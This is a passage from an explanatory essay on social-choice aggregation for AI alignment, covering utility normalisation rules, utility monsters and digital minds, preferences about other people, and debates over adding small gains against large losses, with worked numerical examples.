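Range normalisation also gives a lot of influence to people who judge every option as either acceptable or unacceptable. In the philosophers' example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Her utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, so when it is converted to a scale from 0 to 1, saving a few lives barely changes the score. The absolutist scale has only two levels, permitted and forbidden, so lying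 lowers the score by a full point. Sophie therefore has to tell the truth, even if she is only 0.000001% sure of the absolutist view. Similarly, a resident who regards every plan as either fine or intolerable has more influence than one who reserves most of the scale for rare disasters.

### Measuring from the average option

Sen criticised the 0-to-1 scale in 1970 by pointing out that other scales look just as fair. One such scale sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes the utilities of all their options add up to 1. When everyone faces the same number of options, this makes the gap between the worst option's utility and the average utility the same for each person. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later asked why one shouldn't equalise the gap between the average and the best instead.

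Both scales treat mirror-image preferences very differently. Suppose that, out of 100 plans, Ann dreads one and Ben longs for one, and each is indifferent between the other 99. Ann's average is very close to her best, so Sepielli's scale stretches her utilities a lot, and her dreaded plan ends up 100 points below the rest. Ben's favourite ends up about 1 point above the rest. Sen's scale does the reverse. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects both scales for this reason, and it is hard to see why a fair rule would give so much more weight to dread than to longing, or the other way round.

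The average also depends on how the options are listed. *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a scale running from the average to the best changes if someone adds a copy of an existing option. In the delivery example, such a scale picks option A. If the list instead includes eleven versions of "no change" that differ only in the colour of the vans, the average plan gets better for the ten and worse for their neighbours. The scale then stretches the ten's utilities and compresses their neighbours', so B wins. With fifteen versions, C wins. The underlying difficulty, which the post raises in its opening, is that a "random policy" could mean random outputs or a random choice among outcomes.

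Its remedy is to replace the average option with a random dictator, a person picked at random whose favourite option is chosen. Copies of an option then make no difference. But in the delivery example, a random dictator chooses A nine times out of ten, so each neighbour falls only 0.2 points short of their best outcome on average, while each street resident falls 10.8 short. If both shortfalls are scaled to one unit, a neighbour's point counts 54 times as much as a street resident's. Adding more people who agree with the neighbours makes the imbalance worse.

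Another choice is whether to rescale utilities for each decision. If they are rescaled and there are only two options, the 0-to-1 scale, Sen's scale and Sepielli's scale all give everybody the same gap between the options, which turns the sum into a majority vote. Majority votes can produce cycles. Suppose Ann ranks three plans A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

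*Statistical normalization methods* proves that any rule of the kind it studies can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A if it rescales for each decision. It recommends setting the scale once, over all the decisions that might come up. This also lets a decision matter more to some people than to others. If every resident's best and worst possible outcomes in life are 100 points apart, the traffic plans span 12 points for the ten and 2 for the rest, which restores the original difference in stakes. But the system then has to know where a delivery plan falls among everything that could ever happen to each resident. The paper accepts that this is difficult, and presents its proposal as the correct standard rather than a practical procedure.

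### Equal say and variance

The paper tentatively favours variance normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that their variance is 1. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average of the squared distances between each number and the set's average.

One argument for this rule treats utilities as coordinates. A neighbour who gives the three plans 2, 1 and 0 sits at the point (2, 1, 0). Someone with no preference sits at a point such as (1, 1, 1) and doesn't affect how the sum ranks the plans. The paper measures a person's influence by the distance from their point to the nearest point of indifference. This distance is √2, or about 1.4, for the neighbour and about 8.5 for a street resident at (−12, −5, 0). If the list of options is fixed and the options are weighted equally, scaling everyone's utilities to the same distance also gives them the same variance.

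In the delivery example, the result is about 196 for A, 100 for B and 0 for C, so the ten people's larger stake has disappeared here too. The argument also depends on using straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Adding up the gaps along each coordinate instead leads to a different rule, MADAM, which equalises the average distance from a person's median option. Using only the largest gap leads back to range normalisation.

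A second argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose nobody knows yet what the others want, and each person in turn gets slightly more influence. On a fair scale, everyone should expect to gain equally from this, judged by their own preferences. The paper proves that variance normalisation is the only rule that satisfies this condition when the same scale is used both to choose the option and to measure the gain. If one counts only how often the extra influence changes the outcome, the only rule that qualifies is a third one, MD, which equalises the average utility gap between two randomly chosen options. Both arguments assume that everyone should have equal influence, so they won't persuade somebody who thinks that people with more at stake should have more.

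The choice of distance already comes up in medical applications. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder by the weights they put on different features of an outcome. It rescales each list of weights to a Euclidean length of 1, then averages the lists. The paper says that this requires a common normalisation, and that another option is to make each person's weights add up to 1.

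Suppose Ann cares only about the years of life a heart transplant adds, and Ben cares equally about years of life and time on the waiting list. If each person's weights are scaled to a geometric length of 1, Ann's are (1, 0) and Ben's are about (0.71, 0.71), so the averages are 0.85 for years and 0.35 for waiting. If each person's weights must instead add up to 1, Ben's are (0.5, 0.5) and the averages are 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose one patient is one unit ahead on years and another is 2.7 units ahead on waiting. Under the first method, the heart goes to the patient who has waited longer, by 0.95 to 0.85. Under the second, it goes to the other patient, by 0.75 to 0.68. The results differ because scaling by geometric length gives more total weight to people who care about several things.

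### One person who wants one thing

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) describes a case in which variance normalisation gives one person complete control. A powerful AI knows everyone's utility functions perfectly, rescales them to the same variance and maximises the sum. Bob, one of the billions of people it serves, wants exactly one option and regards all the others as equally bad. Cederborg argues that the AI will do what Bob wants even if everyone else thinks it is the worst thing that could happen.

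Say there are N options, and Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/N, the variance is (N − 1)/N², and its square root, the standard deviation, is √(N − 1)/N. Dividing by the standard deviation to bring the variance to 1 puts Bob's favourite

N/√(N − 1)

points above everything else, which is slightly more than √N. With three options, this is about 2.1 points. With a million, it is about 1,000.

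With a variance of 1, everyone else's best and worst options must be at least 2 points apart. The gap is exactly 2 when they love half of the options and hate the other half. If n people of this kind all hate Bob's favourite, they lose at most 2n points in total when it is chosen. So Bob wins once √N is greater than 2n, or N is greater than 4n². Against 99 neighbours, he needs about 39,200 options. He can't win with three delivery plans, but in a search through a million, his gain of 1,000 points far exceeds the neighbours' loss of 198. Against 8 billion people, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options.

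Most people's utilities are more spread out than that, which helps them against Bob. Cederborg replies that an ordinary person has many options close to the best and many close to the worst, since one can always change small details of a good or bad future. His reply holds if there are enough of these options. If each of the n people has at least M options at the top and M at the bottom, each person's rescaled range is at most √(2N/M), where N is the total number of options, and Bob wins whenever M is greater than 2n², regardless of N.

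For 8 billion people, M has to be about 1.3 × 10²⁰. A number that large is plausible for the choices Cederborg has in mind, such as which AI to build next. In one of his examples, every person has a delegate with between 0 and 10²⁰ votes, so there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to set the votes of just two delegates.

Bob's complete indifference to everything else is much harder to believe. Suppose he also has some ordinary preferences among the other options, with a standard deviation equal to a fraction d of the height of his one peak. His favourite can then never stand more than about 1/d points above the rest, however many options there are. For Bob to outvote 8 billion people who each lose 2 points, d has to be below one 16-billionth. Even a mild preference for not having a toothache would make d larger than that. In the neighbourhood of 100 people, though, d only has to be below about half a percent,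 and a resident that obsessed with one delivery plan isn't hard to imagine. If the system relied on people's reports, someone could also falsely report preferences like Bob's.

Cederborg says that MADAM and MD have the same problem. They are in fact worse, because Bob's lead grows in proportion to N instead of √N, so he can defeat his 99 neighbours with about 200 options under MADAM and about 400 under MD. Range normalisation stops him, because it puts his favourite only 1 point above the rest, like anyone else's. If several people each want a different single option and the list is long enough, variance normalisation still lets one of them decide, and everyone else can only influence which one.

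In the comments on the post, critics mostly questioned whether anyone would build such a system. Seth Herd argued that developers are much more likely to build AI that follows instructions, and would rather it served their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg answered that an instruction-following AI could be a first step towards one that acts for all of humanity, so the problem might only arise later. He also thinks the rule is much safer in the setting that *Statistical normalization methods* mainly discusses, where one person is unsure which moral theory is right. That person chooses among far fewer options, and one moral theory rarely favours an outcome because another counts it as bad.

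A more direct reply is to stop counting all options equally. If Bob likes a share p of the options, the calculation puts his favourites 1/√(p(1 − p)) points above the rest. Suppose Bob insists that the vans leave at exactly 9:07 and nobody else cares about the minute. Listing each plan once for every possible minute of departure, instead of once for each day, makes p 1,440 times smaller and the gap about 38 times larger, provided p was already small.

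*Statistical normalization methods* weights options by how probable they seemed before any evidence. If Bob's favourite plan has a probability of 10%, it scores only 3.3 points above the rest, too little to threaten his neighbours' interests. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so in a list of a million plans, at least one has a probability of a millionth or less. For a resident who wants only that plan, it scores at least 1,000 points above the rest.

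## Utility monsters and preferences about other people

Bob, who wanted only one thing, got his way because a rescaling rule magnified his wish. But even if the scale is right, so that a point means the same for everyone, one being can still end up with nearly everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection to utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A theory that maximises total utility then seems to require everyone else to give up everything for them.

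### Why diminishing returns matter

Suppose a system has 100 units of a resource to divide among 99 ordinary people and one monster. If moving a little of the resource from one of them to another would raise the weighted sum, the system hasn't found the best division yet. At the best division,

wi·ui′(xi)

has the same value for everyone who receives anything. Here xi is person i's share and ui′(xi) is their marginal utility, the rate at which their utility rises as they get more.

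In this example, every weight is 1 and each ordinary person's utility is ln x, the natural logarithm of their share x. Doubling that share always adds about 0.69 points, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The monster's utility is 100·ln x. The sum is largest when the marginal utilities, 1/x for an ordinary person and 100/x for the monster, are equal, which happens when the monster has 100 times as much as each of the others. The monster therefore gets 100/199 of the resource, or about 50.3 of the 100 units, and everyone else gets about half a unit. Compared with an equal split, the other 99 people lose about 68 points in total and the monster gains about 392.

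How resources are divided depends on the shape of the utility curves. If an ordinary person's utility from x units is x and the monster's is 100x, each unit always adds 1 point when it goes to an ordinary person and 100 when it goes to the monster, so maximizing the sum of utilities gives the monster everything.

| Ordinary utility | Monster's utility | Monster's share | Each ordinary share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
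| −1/x | −100/x | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| ln x | 100·ln x | 50.3 | 0.50 |
| √x | 100·√x | 99.0 | 0.01 |
| x | 100x | 100 | 0 |

The monster's utility is 100 times the ordinary one in every row, and the rows differ only in how fast returns diminish. In the last row, even a multiplier of 1.01 would be enough for the monster to get all 100 units. With logarithmic utility, a monster among eight billion people would get 100 times an ordinary share, which would barely reduce anyone else's.

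Utility curves can also differ in shape from one being to another. Barta (2021) sorts utility monsters by the shape of their curves in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, and one type has a low marginal utility that never falls. Suppose there are 100 units to share, and x units give each of 99 ordinary people a utility of ln x and the monster a utility of 2x. The system serves the ordinary people first, until each has half a unit and their marginal utility has dropped to 2. The monster gets the remaining 50.5 units. If the supply grows to 1,000 units, the ordinary people still get half a unit each and the monster gets 950.5. Barta compares this to a king who feeds his peasants, but never until they are full, and lets his court gorge on the rest.

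Some unequal divisions are surely harmless. Barta points out that tall people need more food than short people, and that a dying patient needs more of a doctor's time than someone with a minor injury. A large enough supply will satisfy everyone if the being with the large appetite can eventually have enough, but not if its appetite has no limit.

### Could anything gain that much?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called Nozick's monster a "deep impossibility". There are billions of people, and a small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve their misery. Parfit argued that for the total to be higher when the monster keeps those resources, its life would have to be millions of times as good as the best life we know of. He thought we can't imagine such a life even dimly, so we shouldn't trust our reactions to the example.

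Parfit was right that the monster's gain has to be enormous, but its life doesn't have to end up wonderful. If eight billion people each lose a point, the monster has to gain more than eight billion points. However, subtracting 1,000 points from its utility, however much of the resource it has, leaves its marginal utility unchanged, so the system divides the resource as before. In the logarithmic example, the monster would take half of the resource and end up with a utility of about −608, while each ordinary person's utility would be just below zero.

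In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell uses this difference between high and low starting points to reply to Nozick. He finds it plausible that welfare has an upper limit. Suppose you could either have fifty more good years for certain or toss a coin that gives you a hundred if it lands heads and kills you instantly if it lands tails. Tossing the coin seems foolish, which suggests that a hundred good years aren't worth twice as much as fifty. One possible reason is that a normal lifespan is long enough for the projects that matter most to a person, so extra years are good but less important.

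An upper limit does restrain the sum. If everybody's welfare has to lie between 0 and 100, a monster can gain at most 100 points. That can't justify taking more than about 1 point each, on average, from 99 neighbours, or more than an eighty-millionth of a point each from eight billion people. (The limit has to be a fact about the beings, though. Imposing the same range on everyone regardless is range normalisation, with all its problems.)

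Suffering is different, because a being that can't die could be in agony for any length of time. Chappell follows Parfit in thinking that there is no plausible limit to how bad this can get. He imagines dividing unowned resources between humans and such a being, where the amount that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the being a year of torture. Maximizing the sum would give the being all the resources, and he thinks that is very plausibly right.

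He then considers a harder case, in which the resources belong to other people who will die without them, and there will be no future generations either way. He admits it is much less obvious that everyone should give up their last few years to relieve the creature, but still thinks a utilitarian can defend it. Objecting may just favour whoever happened to hold the resources at the start.

On this view, Nozick's example misleads people in one of two ways. They may picture a contented being that becomes only slightly happier, but then feeding everyone to it would lower total well-being. Or they may believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Prioritarians face a similar problem, which Chappell credits to Theron Pummer. If one being is badly off enough, the slightest relief for it could justify great harm to everyone else.

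People may still disagree with Chappell about a smaller case. One being is at −220 and nine others are at −200. Ten doses of a drug are available, and each dose relieves 2 points of suffering in the first being or 1 point in any of the others. Giving the first being all ten doses brings everyone to −200 and improves the total by 20 points. Giving everyone one dose leaves the first at −218 and the others at −199, which improves the total by 11. Some people prefer the second plan because everybody gets something. Chappell thinks it is unfair to treat the being with the greatest need like the rest, but he accepts that he could be wrong.

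None of this answers Nozick's own complaint about using some people for the benefit of others, however large the benefit. He wanted firm limits on what anyone may do to a person. Barta objects that a ban on required sacrifice would excuse someone who lets a girl drown in a shallow pond to avoid getting wet. That shows the limits need exceptions for rescues that require little of the rescuer, but not that a system may take someone's last food because another being would enjoy it more.

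### Digital minds as real examples

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that software could one day fit Nozick's description of a utility monster, assuming that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. They call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into its own well-being a "super-beneficiary", because they thought "monster" could be offensive. A "super-patient" is a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans. In the weighted sum, a super-beneficiary has a steep utility function and a super-patient has a large weight, which have the same effect.

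The paper lists nine routes to super-beneficiaries. One depends on there being many minds, since software can copy itself quickly, but most could apply to a single mind.

A digital mind could have more welfare than a person because it runs faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person and live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its pleasures could also be more intense. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal can gain it nearly as much, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could design a mind whose pleasures are as strong as the worst human pains, and leave out the boredom that makes human pleasures fade. Finally, a digital mind could be larger. If welfare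 grows faster than the cost of running minds as they get bigger, the highest total welfare comes from a few giant minds.

A speed advantage can produce the same kind of utility monster as in the table. Suppose a mind lives K subjective years while everyone else lives one, and each year's utility is the logarithm of the resources available for that year. Spreading x units evenly over K years gives a total utility of K·ln(x/K), which is K·ln x minus a constant. This is the logarithmic monster's utility function with K in place of 100, up to that constant. At K = 1,000, the mind would get 91% of the resource in a group with 99 ordinary people.

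But Shulman and Bostrom expect that at first, running a mind twice as fast will take roughly twice the hardware. Each extra unit of resources would then give the mind more subjective time of the same quality, so its utility would rise linearly until the hardware neared its limits. Like the king's court, the mind would take every unit that the others don't need more urgently. Chappell's coin toss counts against this linear rise, because it suggests that later years add less to a single life than earlier ones. If so, each extra unit would add less utility than the one before.

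Other routes look less threatening. A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a certain red button once. Fully satisfying it would take almost no resources, and any more would not benefit it, so such minds could make large demands only if there were many of them. Some theories of well-being also exclude preferences that seem pointless, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass.

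Shulman and Bostrom find it harder to make sense of a mind with superhumanly strong preferences, because utility functions have no natural common unit. Rules that give everyone an equal say mostly prevent such a mind from dominating. Shulman and Bostrom object that these rules could also give a digital thermostat as much say as a psychologically complex mind.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the paper for conflating two ways digital minds could outweigh people. A super-beneficiary is, by definition, an individual that benefits more from resources than any human does. A large population of digital minds could outweigh humanity even if none of them were super-beneficiaries. The distinction matters for the usual replies, since an upper limit on one being's welfare does not limit the total welfare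 of a trillion beings. The individual version depends on more speculative claims about what a single mind can feel.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income and counts digital minds as citizens. If it distributes money according to how much good each payment does, it may have to choose between a day of life for a human and a year for a digital mind.

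"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise between humans and super-beneficiaries, which are beings that get far more well-being from resources than humans do. Giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01% is about 99.99% as good, by a utilitarian standard, as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because a future economy could be astronomically rich.

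That second figure again depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose human welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, today's level counts as zero, and total future wealth is ten billion times what humans have now. The 0.01% share is a million times today's wealth, but it gives humans only 60% of the gain they would get from having everything. Reaching 90% would take a total of 10⁴⁰ times today's wealth. With the steeper curve in the table's first row, the small share gives humans over 99.99% of the full gain, so the compromise looks good under both curves but much better under the steeper one.

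A system that maximises the sum would give humans their 0.01% only if those resources did at least as much good with them as anywhere else. Shulman and Bostrom defend the compromise on other grounds, including doubt about which moral theory is right and the wish to avoid conflict.

### When people care about each other

A person can also gain or lose influence because of how other people feel about them. So far, each resident's utility has depended only on what happened to that resident. If utility measures the strength of preferences, it will often depend on what happens to other people too. John Harsanyi thought it should, and argued in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, with their own pleasure secondary.

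Write vj for how well person j's own life goes, and suppose person i's utility is

ui = vi + the sum of cij·vj over everyone else

where cij measures how much i cares about j. A coefficient of 0.5 means that i would give up half a point to get j a full point. A negative one means that i would pay to make j worse off. Adding up everybody's utilities with equal weights gives person j's welfare an effective weight of

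1 + the sum of cij over everyone else

So each person counts once for themselves, and again for everyone who cares about them.

In the delivery example, suppose each of the 90 neighbours has a coefficient of −0.02 towards each of the ten people on the busy street. This is a mild dislike, since a neighbour would give up a point only to make somebody on that street lose at least 50. But 90 such coefficients add up to −1.8, which lowers the weight of each of the ten from 1 to −0.8. Option A now scores 180 + 0.8 × 120 = 276, against 130 for option B.

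The system will even hurt the ten when nobody else gains anything. Suppose a fourth plan is to park the vans outside their houses all night with the engines running. Each of the ten loses 5 points, and nobody else's life is affected. The plan scores 50 × 0.8 = +40, so the system ranks it above leaving things alone.

The weight turns negative once the average coefficient falls below −1/90, or about −0.011. In a city of a million people, an average dislike of just over one millionth would be enough. The Pareto principle doesn't prevent this, because the ten object to the plan and the neighbours favour it. Every utility function still has a weight of 1, and the negative weight appears only when one rewrites the sum in terms of each person's welfare.

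Affection works the same way in the other direction. If the neighbours' coefficients are +0.02, each of the ten has a weight of 2.8. Option A then scores −156 and option B scores −50, so the system leaves the street alone. The same arithmetic works against people with few friends. Suppose Ann and Ben need the same kidney. Five relatives each care about Ann with a coefficient of 0.1, and nobody cares about Ben in this way. Ann's weight is 1.5 and Ben's is 1, so Ann gets the kidney even if it would do Ben 40% more good.

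The coefficient covers more than the relatives' grief. If they suffer when Ann dies, their suffering is part of their own welfare, and there is good reason to include it in the sum. But the coefficient would apply even if they lived abroad and never learned what happened to her.

Counting preferences about other people can also favor the selfish. Suppose four altruists and one egoist share 90 units of a resource, and each person's welfare is the logarithm of their share. Each altruist's utility is their own welfare plus 0.25 times the welfare of each of the other four people, while the egoist's utility is only their own welfare. Adding the five utilities gives the egoist's welfare a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 and each altruist's a weight of 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75. Because welfare is logarithmic, the sum is highest when shares are proportional to these weights, so the egoist gets 20 units and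 each altruist gets 17.5.

Giving everyone the same total say makes the gap larger. If each person's coefficients, including the one on their own welfare, have to add up to 1, each altruist puts 0.5 on their own welfare and 0.125 on each of the others', while the egoist puts 1 on their own. The egoist now gets 27 units and each altruist gets 15.75. Each altruist wanted half of the resource for themselves and an eighth for the egoist, but the egoist receives 30% of it. This counts against defending the split on the grounds that altruists get part of what they want when somebody else does well.

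People may also care about each other's total utility, including the part that comes from caring about others. Suppose Ann and Ben each add 0.9 times the other's utility to their own welfare. A point of welfare for Ann raises Ben's utility by 0.9, which raises Ann's by another 0.81, and so on. The series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... adds up to 10, so a point for either of them counts ten times as much as a point for someone without such ties. A devoted couple can therefore become a utility monster even if neither of them gets unusual benefit from anything. At a coefficient of 1, the series grows without limit.

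### Which preferences to leave out

Harsanyi thought some preferences should be left out of the sum. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", he first replaces people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He then excludes those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites for the opposite view, held that even a sadist's pleasure isn't bad in itself.

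Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his distinction between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin wanted to ignore all external preferences, including kind ones, because counting them gives some people's interests double weight. The relatives' wish that Ann should have the kidney would then not be counted, and Ann's and Ben's own interests would each count once.

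A critic can answer that nobody is counted twice, because Ann and her relatives each have one utility function with a weight of 1. If her relatives care more about her survival than about anything they could get for themselves, ignoring that wish seems to give them less than full weight. Whether Ann's survival is double counted depends on what the sum is meant to add up. It is counted too many times if the sum adds up how well people's lives go, but not if it adds up what people want, since each person's wish is then counted once.

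The two exclusions can lead to different decisions. Suppose 45 neighbours have a coefficient of +0.02 towards each of the ten and the other 45 have −0.02. Counting everything gives each of the ten a weight of 1, because the positive and negative feelings cancel. Dworkin's rule also gives each a weight of 1, so the system picks option A in both cases. Removing only the malice, as Harsanyi does, gives each a weight of 1.9, and the system leaves the street as it is.

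Dworkin's rule can also override a choice that everyone supports. Suppose Ann and Ben have a daughter, Cara. One plan gives each parent 1 point and gives Cara nothing. The other gives Cara 1.5 points and gives the parents nothing. Each parent has a coefficient of 0.8 towards Cara and 0 towards the other parent. The second plan is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to each parent and the first is worth 1, so all three people prefer the second. A system that ignores external preferences counts 2 points for the first plan and 1.5 for the second, so it picks the first.

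Removing malice can also break unanimity. If two feuding neighbours each have a coefficient of −2 towards the other, both would welcome a plan that takes a point from each of them, because each loses 1 but enjoys the other's loss as much as a gain of 2. A system that ignored their malice would reject the plan, though few people would mind.

Stuart Russell uses the same kind of formula to discuss the problem for AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks designers can reasonably make machines ignore the wish to harm others. He also observes that envy and pride, which depend on how one's own life compares with someone else's, work just like sadism in the formula.

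Suppose each neighbour's utility rises by 0.02 for every point by which their own welfare exceeds that of each of the ten. Expanding the formula gives each neighbour a coefficient of 1.2 on their own welfare and −0.02 on the welfare of each of the ten. Each of the ten again has a total weight of −0.8. If the designers set only the negative coefficients to zero, each of the ten returns to a weight of 1, but the neighbours keep their 1.2, so their envy gives them 20% more influence than the people they envy. A proper correction has to remove both parts, which requires the system to identify that both came from envy.

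The system may not be able to distinguish malice from self-interest. A neighbour with a coefficient of −0.02 towards each of the ten values options A, B and C at 4.4, 2 and 0. A neighbour with no ill will who gains more from faster deliveries could assign the same values, and the two would then make the same choices among the three plans or lotteries over them. Asking about the plan with the idling vans could distinguish them, because only the malicious neighbour favours it, but a delivery company is unlikely to include that plan in a survey.

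Even when the system knows what people want, their reasons can be hard to classify. Someone who wants a thief to go to prison wants another person to be worse off, and so does someone who supports a tax on the rich because they think large fortunes are unfair. Harsanyi would presumably keep some of these wishes and drop others. Dworkin's rule would drop a stranger's wish to end slavery along with a bigot's wish to bring it back. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) also distinguishes personal preferences that are based on external ones. A resident may ask for a parcel locker on a different street for his own use, but want it there only because he despises the people who use the nearest one.

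Measuring welfare instead of preferences avoids some of these cases. The relatives who never learn of Ann's death lose nothing, and a neighbour's opinion of the ten doesn't change how well that neighbour's life goes. But if the neighbour enjoys watching the idling vans from a window, a sum of pleasure includes that enjoyment unless somebody excludes it. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed a more general rule, that we only have to respect people's legitimate interests. Harsanyi noted that Nelson gave no clear formal test of which interests are legitimate. He thought a satisfactory theory of this would be a major step forward for utilitarianism, but left the problem for another occasion.

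## Small gains to many against large losses to a few

Suppose the system measures everyone's utility perfectly, one point means the same for everybody, and the group contains no utility monsters and no malice. The sum can still approve plans that many people find unacceptable. If a plan costs one person L points and gives each of n others e points, the total changes by ne − L, which is positive whenever

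n > L/e

In a weighted sum, enough gains, however small, outweigh any loss. If a plan takes all 20 of one resident's points and gives everyone else a hundredth of a point, it lowers the sum in a neighbourhood of 100 people but raises it once more than 2,000 others benefit.

Giving the loser extra weight only raises the number of winners needed for the sum to favor the plan. With a weight of w on the loser, the condition becomes n > wL/e, so a weight of 10 raises the threshold from 2,000 winners to 20,000. A chatbot with a hundred million users can easily exceed either threshold.

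### The separateness of persons

Someone who goes to the dentist accepts an hour of pain to avoid years of toothache. That makes sense because the same person gets the pain and the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarianism applies this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's lives belonged to one person. He concluded that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick made the same complaint three years later. He argued that no larger being both makes the sacrifice and gets the reward, and that the person who makes the sacrifice has only one life.

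*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (Mougan and Brand, 2023) applies this objection to fairness metrics, which are statistical measures of how a model treats different people and groups. It draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that whatever is good must be good for somebody. If Adam would enjoy something more than Eve would, giving it to him is better for Adam and worse for Eve, but the higher total is not better for anyone.

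A utilitarian can accept all of this and still add up people's interests. The total doesn't have to be good for some further person, because utilitarians use it to decide who gets something that Adam and Eve can't both have. Taken literally, the objection would also count against rescuing two drowning people instead of one. That rescue isn't better for the one who drowns, but few people think this makes it wrong.

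### Jones in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon sharpened the objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match to millions of people, and the only way to help him is to interrupt the broadcast (for about fifteen minutes, in the version Politika recounts). Suppose rescuing Jones now saves him 1,000 points and the interruption takes a thousandth of a point from each viewer. With more than a million viewers, their total loss is greater than his gain, so maximizing the sum means leaving Jones there until the match ends.

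Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them or to some other single person. Jones can object to being left in agony, while a viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football but can't add that millions of others would miss them too. We should rescue Jones because he has by far the strongest individual complaint.

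Defenders of the sum often reply that diminishing returns protect people who are badly off. This is true when the winners have to share what the loser gives up. Suppose that utility is the natural logarithm of a person's resources, and that Ann has 1 unit and everyone else has 100. Taking nine tenths of Ann's unit lowers her utility by 2.3. Dividing it among the others raises their total utility by about 0.009, whether there are a thousand of them or a million, because each person's gain shrinks as the number of people grows.

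But an extra television viewer takes nothing from the others, so each one adds a full thousandth of a point to the total weighed against Jones. Much of what AI systems do resembles the broadcast. If a developer changes a chatbot's default manner, every user gets the change at once, and one user's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

### What happens if we refuse to add

Comparing people one at a time avoids the trouble with Jones, but it leads to strange results in other cases. In a case from the philosopher John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same complaint against being left to drown. If complaints don't add up, the lifeguard should apparently toss a coin, which gives everyone an even chance. On average, three people would die instead of one.

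Some contractualists accept the coin toss. Others say that the lone swimmer's claim cancels the claim of one of the five, and the remaining four break the tie. If the lifeguard tosses a coin anyway, those four can complain that their presence made no difference. Michael Otsuka objected that their claims win only in combination with the one already cancelled, so this argument still relies on adding claims together.

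Comparing people one at a time is harder to defend when their burdens are unequal. Derek Parfit compared one person in agony for a hundred years with a million people in agony for a hundred years minus a day. The first person has a slightly stronger complaint than any of the million, so comparing people one at a time seems to require sparing that one person. In another case, Blue and a million others will all die at 30. Doctors can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue has 35 years at stake and nobody else has more than five, so the same method favors Blue, and the others lose five million years of life in total.

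Parfit suggested that we side with people like Jones because they would otherwise be so badly off, not because of how much they stand to lose. He proposed that people's claims get stronger the worse off they are, and that these claims can then be added together. This gives a sensible answer for Blue, who starts no worse off than the others. But unless the extra strength has no limit, enough small benefits can still outweigh Jones's agony. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still finds it appealing to ground morality in what we can justify to each other, but says that developing a specific moral theory from this idea may well have been a mistake.

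Ordinary attitudes to risk also support adding. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, starts from two judgments that he thinks most people share. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. It is also better for those five million people to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. If "better than" is transitive, then one death is better than five million headaches.

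The second judgment is the weak point. It is most convincing when we think about people separately and imagine one person accepting a tiny risk to avoid a headache. It is less convincing when we remember that five people will probably die, and the first judgment is based on counting those deaths together.

### Adding up only comparable losses

Many philosophers want to rescue both Jones and the five swimmers. Partial (or limited) aggregation is meant to allow this. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) defines it as the view that many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious harm, but no number of trivial harms can.

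*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2024) illustrates the view with four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two cases of each harm balance one case of the next worse harm. A harm counts against another only if it is at most two steps less serious. So four lost limbs balance one death and five outweigh it, but no number of lost fingers counts against a death.

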